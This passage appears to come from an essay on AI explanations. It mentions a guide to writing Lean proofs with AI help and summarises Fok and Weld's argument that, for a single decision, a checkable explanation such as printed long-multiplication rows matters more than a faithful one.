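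Writing formal proofs has also become easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results.

Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, being able to check an explanation matters more than whether it is faithful. Printed rows of long multiplication, for example, can help a reader check the product 31,824,411 even if the model didn't use them. A faithful list of the model's millions of internal numbers wouldn't help the reader check it. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can do. Someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot with a hundred more multiplications could also learn this by giving it several new ones and checking the answers with a calculator.
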